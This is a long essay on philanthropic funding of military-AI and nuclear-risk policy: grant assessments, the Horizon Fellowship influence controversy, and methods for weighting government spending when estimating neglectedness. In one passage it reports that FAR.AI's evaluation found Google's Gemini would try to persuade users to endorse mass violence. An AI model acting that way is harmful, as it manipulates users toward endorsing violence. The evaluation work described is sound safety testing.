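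His doubts about large forums have held up fairly well. The Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM, a series of international summits on military AI, and both the United States and China endorsed its first statement in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the second, in 2024, and neither endorsed the third, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. But an incidents agreement would need the consent of the same two governments, so their withdrawal is also a bad sign for Ruhl's preferred approach. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after the third summit, still described confidence-building measures as an opportunity that governments' current decisions could affect.

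Matt Lerner, Founders Pledge's head of research, looked back on the report in 2026 in *What happens when war gets automated?*. The report cited a forecast of the chance of an autonomous assassination by 2025, a question the forecasting site Metaculus resolved as "no". It also cited Anthony Aguirre's estimate that AI could bring the cost of killing someone in war below $400. Lerner thought Ukraine's drones had almost reached that figure at about $1,000, although this is two and a half times as much.

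Lerner said much less about strategic risks. He wrote that the report's prediction of dangerously fast battlefield decisions might already have come true in American operations against Iran, but did not discuss the incidents agreement. He claimed some credit for the Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons because the fund had paid for earlier US-China talks on AI. The forecasts can be used to test whether Ruhl understood the danger, but they cannot show whether Founders Pledge's grants reduced it.

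Lerner said that the money for dialogues goes largely to coffee, pastries and conference rooms, and that the money for research often pays for a professor's release from teaching. Grants can be this small partly because universities and think tanks already pay many of the people involved. A calculation that counts only the grant leaves out the value of their time.

### The appeal for more donors

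Coefficient Giving argues that the source of a policy grant matters as well as its size, unlike with bed nets, which protect children whoever pays for them. A conservative think tank may have more influence with conservative officials if its donors are recognisably conservative, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, declines some projects that Coefficient considers outstanding, and Coefficient suggested that these might include certain conservative groups.

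Coefficient also wanted other donors to correct its mistakes. It admitted it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a separate fund had already been supporting such work. This admission is more persuasive than most of its appeal because Coefficient had little to gain from it.

Coefficient published no calculation behind its claim that it can usually offer outside donors projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The comparison is with the least valuable grant that Good Ventures would still make, so if that grant does almost nothing, five times as much may not be worth having. The offer was also for people giving at least $250,000 a year with advice from Coefficient's staff, so someone choosing a charity alone can't assume they would get the same return.

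The claim dates from October 2025, before Coefficient's commitments to AI safety roughly tripled. Outside donors may have an even larger advantage now if Good Ventures has since had to accept weaker projects, but their advantage has shrunk if Good Ventures or the newer funders have taken up the best projects that Good Ventures used to leave to others.

Most of the successes Coefficient listed were things its grantees produced, such as data on AI progress and courses that enrolled more than 4,500 people. The best example is probably Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that evaluators use before companies release a model. Governments would have needed such a test, so Coefficient's contribution was presumably to make a good one available sooner. None of the examples concerned how armed forces use AI, although work on controls built into chips and on protecting models from theft came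 fairly close.

Longview has a different kind of evidence that good projects lack money. In 2025 it joined Founders Pledge, Carnegie Corporation of New York and the foundation PAX sapiens in a consortium to reduce nuclear dangers. The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. The members judged more than $68 million worth of proposals promising, but awarded only $5.4 million, to 12 projects.

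That is a large gap, but the members themselves chose the word "promising", and some of the rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere. The next dollar would also go to the thirteenth-best project, or perhaps the fortieth, where it could do much less good than the average dollar given to the first 12.

According to Founders Pledge's own accounts, its fund received $8.25 million in 2025 and granted $1.68 million. In early December it held $7.46 million, more than twice what it had granted in its whole history. It had good reasons to hold cash, since much of the money had arrived late in the year and Founders Pledge wants a reserve for sudden crises. But a donor who gave that December was mostly adding to the reserve, and the good the gift did would depend on grants the fund had not yet chosen.

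### Funders as judges of their own work

In its 2024 guide to advanced AI, Founders Pledge called governments under-resourced and ill-equipped, and said philanthropists "can and must step in". Two years later, its grants were partly meant to help agencies that have legal powers or official duties but small staffs. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists $500,000 for FAR.AI and $200,000 for Apart Research, two non-profits preparing tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office needed such tests because it was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026. If regulators use them to make companies fix a dangerous model, the $700,000 will have achieved a great deal.

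Founders Pledge justified the larger grant by citing FAR.AI's earlier work on Google's Gemini. FAR.AI had found that Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. This result is impressive, but it came before the new grant. Similarly, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already adopted the EvalEval Coalition's format for reporting test results when the coalition received a $63,000 grant. These are good reasons to trust the grantees, but they do not show what the additional money achieved.

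An organisation will find it even harder to be objective about a project it helped to design. Ruhl's research for Founders Pledge identified the ending of nuclear wars as a neglected subject. Founders Pledge then worked with Lewis to develop the $400,000 proposal and presented the grant in its impact report. Its close involvement may well have improved the project, but it also meant that Founders Pledge was reporting on work it had helped to shape.

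The method that Founders Pledge uses to choose projects can magnify errors. Founders Pledge looks for "impact multipliers", features that make one opportunity more effective than another, and prefers projects that combine several. Suppose a researcher believes that a subject is five times as neglected as the alternatives, three times as dangerous and twice as easy to influence. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that work on the subject is 30 times as good a use of money. If each estimate is double what it should be, the true figure is less than 4.

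A donor may also be wrong about whether success would be good. One reader of Founders Pledge's 2024 guide objected to the organization's separate work on nuclear war, which he thought suggested that a nuclear exchange could stay limited. He thought promoting this view did more harm than good, because some politicians and officers already held it. Founders Pledge can answer that a plan for stopping a nuclear war might save hundreds of millions of lives if deterrence fails. But if the plan also made leaders slightly more willing to use the first weapon, it could cause more deaths than it prevented, and the risk would grow as the project persuaded more officials.

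## The case that outside influence does harm

People who think outside funders and experts do harm usually make one of three complaints. Private donors may gain power over public decisions without answering to voters. A wealthy donor's main concern may crowd out other people's concerns. Well-meant advice may also make the world more dangerous, which is what one reader feared about Founders Pledge's work on nuclear war. Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others, since a donor who published every grant and funded people of every opinion could still help start an arms race.

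### The Horizon Fellowship

Much of the argument about private money in AI policy has been over the Horizon Fellowship, which pays experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work in Washington. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, got the idea while recruiting for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He kept meeting people who understood the technology but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy, and very few programmes could train them, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided nearly $3 million for the first cohort in 2022 and housed the programme until Zwetsloot and his colleagues had set up a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

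Applicants to the Horizon fellowship answer written questions, interview, provide references and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows then train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, in how the government works and how to write for policymakers. After that, they approach the offices they want to join, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. The host office directs the fellow's work for a year or two while Horizon pays the salary. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates $70,000. Horizon kept pay well below what AI companies offer because it wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

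In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the programme controversial. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also working at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, on two congressional committees important to AI rules, and at think tanks including RAND. Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets non-profits pay people to work in Congress or a federal agency.

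Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also thought they should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. He described Horizon as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress, and called this a conflict of interest.

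Open Philanthropy had close ties to two AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main donor Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. A spokesman, Mike Levine, said the officer had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment into philanthropy. If both statements are accurate, greed is an unlikely motive. Stretton's other concern, about policy interests, is harder to answer, because Open Philanthropy had strong views on which AI dangers Congress should address and was paying people who might help write the bills.

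Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks or send them to particular congressional offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

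Zwetsloot also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. This rule would exclude a donor who asked for a particular bill, but not one who expected most people drawn to such a programme to share his concerns.

The offices mostly played down the fellows' influence. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

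The Washington Examiner's later report, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted placements with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. It described two fellows who had worked on export controls, and said that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Neither outlet identified a provision that would have been different without a fellow. Horizon's admirers have no such evidence either, and anyone who believes outsiders add little should consider the programme wasteful rather than sinister.

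Horizon has in principle become less dependent on its first funder, but its 2023 funding casts doubt on that. Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one funder among several, and Horizon had some others by then. Yet Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave it $11.8 million that year, according to the Washington Examiner, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

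The programme has grown to more than 100 fellows and alumni, and it now pays better. For the cohort starting work in 2027, it offered $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, a new level for people with about 12 or more years' experience. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks, while the others can also apply to Congress or the executive branch. Horizon has also added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, some at the Pentagon.

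### Power without votes

When a senator takes bad advice, voters can remove the senator but not the donor who paid the adviser. Horizon's defenders can say that the senator still decides, which is a good answer when the senator knows where the advice came from and has someone else to ask. In 2023 few offices had anyone else. Three years later, when Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, set out to hire a personal aide to work only on AI, it appeared that no House member yet had one (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*).

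Secrecy makes the problem worse. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks. RAND's spokesman told Politico that the plan was still a draft and that the money had not influenced its recommendations. Congressional staff presumably see private drafts from many people, but opponents of licensing could hardly respond to a plan they had never seen.

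By 2026 the complaint about unelected donors was being used as a political attack. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reported in September that official Defense Department accounts had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Critics on the left have objected to the same donors for different reasons. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that the movement's moral theory helps shield the power of very rich people.

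These attacks matter to a donor even when they are unfair. If officials associate a sensible rule for testing weapons with a movement they despise, they may reject the rule because of who paid for the research. Some of the attackers have their own interests. Shyam Sankar, who compared the AI safety movement to Marxism, is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon.

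### Who would pay instead

An official who stopped listening to people funded by foundations would still hear from people paid by someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Where Congress lacks its own experts, company briefings fill the gap. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The whole first cohort of Horizon fellows cost less than a twentieth of that. The comparison somewhat understates Horizon's influence, because fellows work inside the office, while lobbyists have to ask for a meeting.

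Many security think tanks take money from arms makers and foreign governments. Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout counted this funding at 50 leading American think tanks in *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), written for the Quincy Institute, which favours a less military foreign policy. They found that the think tanks had received more than $110 million from foreign governments and nearly $35 million from large defence contractors over about five years. These totals are minimums, because 18 of the 50 disclosed none of their donors. The Atlantic Council received the most from both sources. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received the second most from contractors, about $6.6 million. Founders Pledge and the Carnegie Corporation have supported CNAS's work on military AI.

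A company that makes drones profits directly when a think tank persuades Congress to buy more of them. A foundation that worries about nuclear war gains nothing comparable from a hotline, so its funding creates less of a financial conflict of interest. But readers may find it harder to guess what the foundation wants, especially if they have never heard of it, and so harder to discount the advice it funds than advice funded by a drone maker, whose motive is easy to guess.

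Government money comes with pressures too. RAND, for example, examines the plans of the same agencies that supply much of its revenue. In February 2026 the Pentagon cancelled 93 fellowships for senior personnel at 22 institutions, including Georgetown, Harvard and MIT. It named possible replacements, chosen partly because they had made few public statements opposing the department, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Pentagon cancels Georgetown’s Senior Service College fellowships* (2026). Officials who learn about strategy only at universities chosen this way will hear less criticism of the Pentagon than they should.

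Horizon and its funder have also pointed to older fellowships as precedents. One is TechCongress, founded by a former House aide, which was in its 11th year in early 2026 and has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs another. Both are reasonable comparisons, although Horizon has since donated to both organizations. Impala, a non-profit data site, lists gifts of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS in its profile *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*.

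### Crowding out other concerns

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also expected licensing to entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and the few other companies that could afford to comply. Levine disagreed, saying the rules would burden only the developers of the most powerful models, giving smaller firms an advantage. Whether smaller firms would benefit depends on where Congress sets the threshold and whether they later want to build models above it.

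Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He thought one concern might displace another because Congress had so little attention for technology that it would act once and move on. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time, which is true but doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's concern about Congress.

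His prediction has not held up well so far. In 2026 members of Congress were considering both a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for the most advanced models and a bill to make chatbots check users' ages, while state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills, according to Transformer. These are still proposals, and Congress may pass only one kind, but three years of attention to catastrophic risks have not pushed the more immediate harms off the agenda.

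Crowding out is easier to see among researchers than in Congress. Open Philanthropy gave the Georgetown centre $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The centre says it has complete discretion over its research, and some of its staff have emphasised present harms. Even so, an analyst whose employer depends on one donor may drop a project that the donor would find foolish, without being told to and without leaving any record.

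Manifund roughly estimates that Coefficient Giving will supply just over half of the AI safety funding expected in 2026, about the same share that the MacArthur Foundation supplied in nuclear security before it left the field. But Coefficient could do damage even without withdrawing its money, if a mistaken belief led it to steer too many people towards the same question.

The favoured school of thought also varies by subject. Christian Ruhl complained that humanitarian questions had crowded out the risk of war between great powers in work on autonomous weapons, which is nearly the opposite of Raji's complaint. A donor who worries about catastrophe may therefore narrow the debate over AI in general but widen the debate over AI weapons.

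### When good intentions backfire

Open Philanthropy, itself a funder, gave the clearest explanation of how advice could do harm. Its essay *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published while Joe Biden was president-elect, discusses *sign uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad. For instance, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. A funder that cannot tell which is more likely does not know whether a successful grant would do good or harm.

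Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100, or 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. Now suppose the chance of success is the same, but there is a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of doing nothing. The expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100), or 20 units, at a cost of $50,000 each. The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value has halved, and the funder may have better uses for the money.

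Leverage multiplies harm as well as benefit, and the example assumes that the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit. If the harm were 200 units, the expected value would be zero, and if it were larger, the donor would do better to keep the money. That assumption is a serious problem in security policy, where a successful grant might make accidents a little rarer and a misguided one might help provoke a war.

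On Open Philanthropy's numbers, a study that could reliably identify the harmful case in advance would raise the expected value from 20 units back to 40, so the study would be worth about 20 units, as much as the grant. This is a good reason to fund research before advocacy, and Open Philanthropy did fund research into which policy goals would help.

Even some goals that sound safe could backfire. Open Philanthropy thought better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems work as intended would be useful, and it supported work on them by Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence, and others. Good tests can keep a faulty weapon out of service, but they can also give commanders enough confidence to field an autonomous weapon years earlier. A rival that sees this may then rush out its own weapon with less testing. I think the benefit is more likely than the harm only if both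 sides test carefully.

Advice about foreign rivals carries a similar risk. Open Philanthropy paid for research and training on technology competition between great powers, which officials could use either to avoid an arms race or to compete harder in one. Anthony Aguirre and Kyle Bogosian's dispute over autonomous weapons was also partly about whether a successful ban would save lives or lead to more deaths.

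Horizon's best defence against the charge of unaccountable influence is that its fellows serve their hosts. The House Science Committee said that its fellow worked to advance the committee's priorities, which included innovation and American competitiveness. The more faithfully fellows do this, the less reason Stretton has to worry about unaccountable influence. But the same loyalty means that a donor who wants to slow a race may be paying the salary of someone who is helping to speed it up.

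If a donor holds back, officials will still act, and they may be just as unsure which of their plans will backfire. The donor therefore has to compare a grant with what officials would do without it.

### What disclosure and rules could fix

David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics for many years, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that placed foreign policy experts in Congress on behalf of the pro-Israel lobby. A public list of each fellow's funders, previous employer and main assignments would cost very little and let journalists and rival groups look for bias.

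Tax filings alone would not be enough to name the funders. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles them, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, where a donor recommends grants but the filing lists the managing charity as the giver. The stated purpose of the larger gift was "HEALTH". Horizon would have to name these donors itself, and some might then stop giving.

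Stretton's proposed ban would work reasonably well if it covered only financial interests. An office could keep a fellow away from any bill that would enrich the fellow's funder or former employer. A ban that covered all policy interests would be much less practical, because Open Philanthropy cares about nearly every important question in AI policy. AI fellows could then do almost no work on AI, and their offices would probably turn to AI companies for help.

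Congress could instead hire its own experts, which Zwetsloot says he would prefer. That would end the donor's control over the salary, but the donor might still influence who gets the job, since many of the best-qualified applicants would be former fellows. More funders with different views would reduce that influence. The Foundation for American Innovation, for example, already runs an AI policy fellowship for conservatives.

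A donor cannot learn from disclosure rules whether a policy will backfire. Before making a grant, the donor can pay someone who expects the policy to do harm to argue against it. If the grant goes ahead, the donor can release the money in stages. It also helps to favour measures that a government can easily undo. Two countries can stop using a hotline in a day, but a weapons programme that employs people in dozens of congressional districts may continue long after its first supporters have changed their minds.

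## How to measure neglectedness when a government already spends heavily

A donor who has decided that a policy would probably do good still has to work out what another grant would add to the government's own spending. The usual method began at Coefficient Giving. The most exact version is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which splits the good done by one more dollar into three ratios and multiplies them:

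good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

A problem's *scale* is the good done per share of it solved, or how much better the world would be without it. Its *solvability* is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, which 80,000 Hours estimates by asking how much of the remaining problem would disappear if people doubled their effort. Its *neglectedness* is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. Another $100,000 increases spending by 1 percent if people already spend $10 million on the problem, but by 0.001 percent if they already spend $10 billion. In general, one dollar raises the existing resources, R, by a fraction of 1/R.

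The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true of any problem. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a serious flaw and compares the cancelling terms to multiplying and then dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, made a milder version of this criticism. He accepted that the three factors multiply to the expected value if they are defined strictly enough, but thought they would then no longer be rules of thumb, and that the strict definitions probably don't match how people use the factors.

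Both criticisms are correct, and they explain why a budget figure alone doesn't show how much additional money would achieve. A donor who concludes that their dollar will do little because the government spends $58.5 billion is assuming something about how returns change as spending grows.

### Why the next dollar usually does less

The standard assumption is that returns are logarithmic. If B is the total benefit and R the resources invested, then B = k × log(R) + c, where k and c are constants. The benefit of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/R. Each doubling of resources adds the same benefit, so going from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a hundredth of the cost.

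Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group, explained why a whole field might behave like this. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost $100,000 and ten that cost $1 million, and the expensive problems are no more valuable than the cheap ones. People who start with the cheapest will spend $100,000 on the first ten, $1 million on the next ten and $10 million on the last ten. Each set brings about the same benefit, so the benefit per dollar falls tenfold from one set to the next.

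This pattern doesn't depend on people choosing projects especially well. Cotton-Barratt found roughly the same result whether he assumed that they knew in advance what resources each project needed and what benefit it would bring, or that they knew nothing and worked on everything at once. In one simulation of the second case, with 100 problems that each required 5 percent more resources than the last, the value of another unit of resources fell to about a quarter of its earlier level as total investment rose from 200 units to 1,000. With logarithmic returns, it would have fallen to a fifth.

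There is some evidence for the pattern in science. As Cotton-Barratt noted, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States also stayed roughly steady while research budgets rose sharply, though there may be other reasons for that.

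Cotton-Barratt thought that lobbying for a range of related policy changes might follow the same law, but he gave no data on lobbying. His argument also holds only if no single success is worth far more than the next best. Security policy may not meet this condition, since one agreement that prevents a war could be worth more than everything else the field ever produces.

He also warned that the approximation breaks down at the beginning and end of a field. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of leading contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature scientific fields, but with the square root in new ones. If one field has 2,000 times the resources of another, an extra dollar there produces a two-thousandth of the benefit under logarithmic returns, but about a forty-fifth under square-root returns. The study of military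 AI is new enough that the square root may be the better guess.

### What belongs in R

Most official money for military AI buys drones, data centres and software. A donor who wants to prevent accidental wars would be wrong to count all of it as work on that problem, and also wrong to assume that none of it is. The sensible course is to give each body's spending a weight for how far it serves the donor's goal, and add up the results:

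R = (weight × spending of the first body) + (weight × spending of the second body) + …

A weight of 1 means that each dollar a body spends does as much for the goal as a dollar spent directly on it, and a weight of 0 means that the body's spending does nothing for the goal.

This example uses $30 million of outside money, with a weight of 1, and the $58.5 billion the Trump administration requested for AI and joint command and control. The $30 million is invented because no published total exists.

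| Weight on official money | R | Value of the next dollar, relative to a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $58.53 billion | 1 |
| 0.1 | $5.88 billion | 10 |
| 0.01 | $615 million | 95 |
| 0.001 | $88.5 million | 660 |
| 0 | $30 million | 1,950 |

A donor has to guess how much weight to give government spending, and changing that weight from 1 to 0 changes the estimated value of a dollar about 2,000-fold. On the scale 80,000 Hours uses to score problems, where two extra points mean a tenfold difference, that is a change of about 6.6 points. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their total scores differ by 4 or more, so a careless choice of weight could matter more than everything else a donor knows about the problem.

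Most of that range comes from weights above 0.001. Lowering the weight from 0.001 to zero can only triple the value of a dollar. Official work equals outside work at a weight of about 0.0005, which counts one official dollar in every 2,000. A donor therefore needs to know whether the official budget contains a few tens of millions of dollars for the same work, but doesn't need an accurate weight for the whole budget. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a testing programme costing $30–75 million in its first year. For a donor whose goal was better testing, that programme alone would double or more than triple R.

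A single average weight can hide such a programme. Suppose that $200 million of the official money pays for tests partly relevant to accidental war, with a weight of 0.3, and another $10 million pays for staff who work on exactly that problem. If the rest has a weight of 0, R is $30 million + $60 million + $10 million, or $100 million. Although the average weight on official money is then only about 0.0012, the next private dollar achieves less than a third of what it would if the government were absent.

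80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* estimates that governments spend around $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, then applies a weight of 0.1 for quality, which reduces the total to $1 billion. The main reason it gives is that governments concentrate on terrorism and on stopping more countries from getting the bomb, and do little to prevent a large war between countries that already have it. It also leaves out most of the money at the National Nuclear Security Administration, where $19.8 billion of a budget of about $25 billion goes on modernising weapons. 80,000 Hours says it is extremely uncertain about the result, which is little more than an educated guess. Even after the adjustment, the total is about 30 times what philanthropists spend.

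The weight given to government spending can also determine whether a funding cut matters. Todd's *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (2024) presents as worrying the MacArthur Foundation's departure, which cut philanthropic funding from $50 million to $30 million a year. If only philanthropy counts, the next dollar became about two-thirds more valuable. Vasco Grilo, a regular writer on the forum, replied that total spending, including governments, was about $4 billion. On his figures, losing $20 million raised the value of the next dollar by about 0.5 percent. Todd agreed that a full account should include all resources, but thought looking at different kinds of money separately was also useful, because a donor ultimately needs a good grant rather than a single number.

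#### Is weighting circular?

Grilo also objected to adjusting spending for its effectiveness. People use neglectedness to estimate how much good a dollar would do, so they can't begin by assuming how much good everyone else's dollars do.

His objection is strong against weights for quality. If a donor decides that Pentagon testers are incompetent, gives their work a weight of 0.05 and then concludes that testing is neglected, the conclusion rests almost entirely on the donor's opinion of the testers. It is much weaker against weights for purpose. Whether an office tests drones for accidental escalation or only for range and accuracy is a factual question, which a donor can often settle using budget documents, contracts and job descriptions. A donor can reduce the circularity by setting weights for purpose first, then adjusting them for quality only where there is specific evidence, such as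 an audit.

The weights also have to match the estimate of solvability. Suppose a donor has good reason to think that another $30 million would remove 1 percent of a danger. If R is $30 million, that money doubles R, so solvability is 1 percent per doubling. If R is $58.53 billion, the same $30 million increases R by only about 0.05 percent, so solvability must be about 1,950 times as high. Neglectedness is lower by the same factor, so the donor gets the same answer either way.

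The table gives different answers because it applies the same figure, a 1 percent reduction in danger per doubling of R, however one measures R. Anyone who enters the full defence budget with that figure is claiming that it would take another $58.53 billion to remove 1 percent of the danger, which is absurd when the work is drafting a hotline agreement. 80,000 Hours normally avoids this by counting only money spent deliberately on a problem and allowing for everything else in its estimate of solvability. It thinks weighted spending should give roughly the same answer if used consistently.

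#### Spending that makes things worse

Some official spending may increase the danger, but giving it a negative weight produces absurd results. If donors spend $30 million on preventing accidental war and a government spends $29 million on something that makes it more likely, R would be $1 million, and the next dollar would appear 30 times as valuable as it would without the government's spending. If the government spent $30 million, R would be zero and the value of a dollar infinite. If it spent $31 million, R would be negative, and a good grant would appear to do harm.

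R measures how many of the cheap and useful projects people have already done, not how well things are going. A reckless drone programme doesn't complete or undo a study of hotlines, so it shouldn't change R. It makes the danger larger, so it belongs in scale. If the programme raises the expected harm by half, then removing 1 percent of the danger does 50 percent more good, and so does each dollar spent on removing it.

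Opposition can also make a problem harder to solve. When a contractor lobbies against a testing rule, the arguments for the rule remain available, but its supporters may need twice as much money to win. That added cost should be counted under solvability. *Against neglectedness* gives an example from climate policy, where activists campaign both for and against nuclear power. Adding up both sides' spending makes the problem look less neglected, even when their efforts cancel out.

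One programme may need more than one entry. For example, the part of a drone budget that pays for safety tests counts towards R, while the effect of fielding the drones counts towards scale.

#### Past and future money

Annual budgets leave out what earlier spending achieved. Cotton-Barratt's argument is about everything invested in a field so far, because earlier work has already solved some of the easy problems. If one field has received $30 million a year for 50 years and another has received the same for five, their totals are $1.5 billion and $150 million. The next dollar should then achieve about ten times as much in the newer field, provided that the old work is still useful.

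A reader of Todd's post, tlevin, made this point about nuclear war. Governments treated it as a top priority for decades, which left behind much research and many institutions. Todd agreed and considered this a significant reason to favour AI safety, which has grown quickly but from almost nothing. The same is true of military AI, although some of the old nuclear work on hotlines and accidents probably carries over.

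Neglectedness also depends on future government spending. If Congress is likely to fund a testing office next year, a donor who pays for similar tests now may only make them happen a few months sooner. That can still be worthwhile if the weapon being tested would enter service during those months.

### When neglect is a poor guide

#### Slow starts

The first dollar spent on a problem may do almost nothing. Donny Feng argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that returns often follow an S-shaped curve, with little benefit at first, then rapid gains and finally a slowdown. He gave passing a law as an example of work with high initial costs. Saulius Šimčikas argued in 2020 that a cause can be too neglected for similar reasons, according to the forum's topic page *Neglectedness*. Someone has to find the experts, learn the subject and persuade officials to take a meeting before any research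 can affect policy.

*Against neglectedness* makes a stronger claim about problems that yield most of their benefit only once they are solved, such as developing a vaccine. If the breakthrough takes 10,000 hours, the first hour is worth as much as the last. An agreement between two navies may be similar, because even a mostly negotiated agreement is worth very little until it is signed.

80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are more common within a single organisation than across a whole problem, and that they may occur only at a very small scale. Expected returns can also diminish when nobody knows how much work is needed. Suppose an agreement is equally likely to take $1 million, $10 million or $100 million of work. The first $1 million then has a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Raising the chance to two in three takes another $9 million, and raising it to certainty takes another $90 million.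 The expected benefit per dollar falls steeply, even though the benefit arrives all at once. Cotton-Barratt reached the same conclusion about single problems of unknown difficulty.

The reply fails where the minimum cost is known. If a useful team needs three people for two years and costs $1.5 million, a donor with $100,000 should find others to share the cost or give to something else. The $100,000 is better spent in a field that already has the first $1.4 million.

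#### Hopeless problems

People may neglect a field because nothing works there. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health but attracts few researchers, partly because many scientists think it is too hard to treat.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* puts the difference in solvability between the problems that people bother to study at 100-fold to 1,000-fold, except in specific circumstances. If doubling the resources for one problem would be expected to solve 10 percent of it, a problem only a tenth as solvable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. Few problems that are solvable in theory are that hard to solve. Neglectedness can vary even more than solvability, so a very neglected problem may be worth working on even if it is unusually hard.

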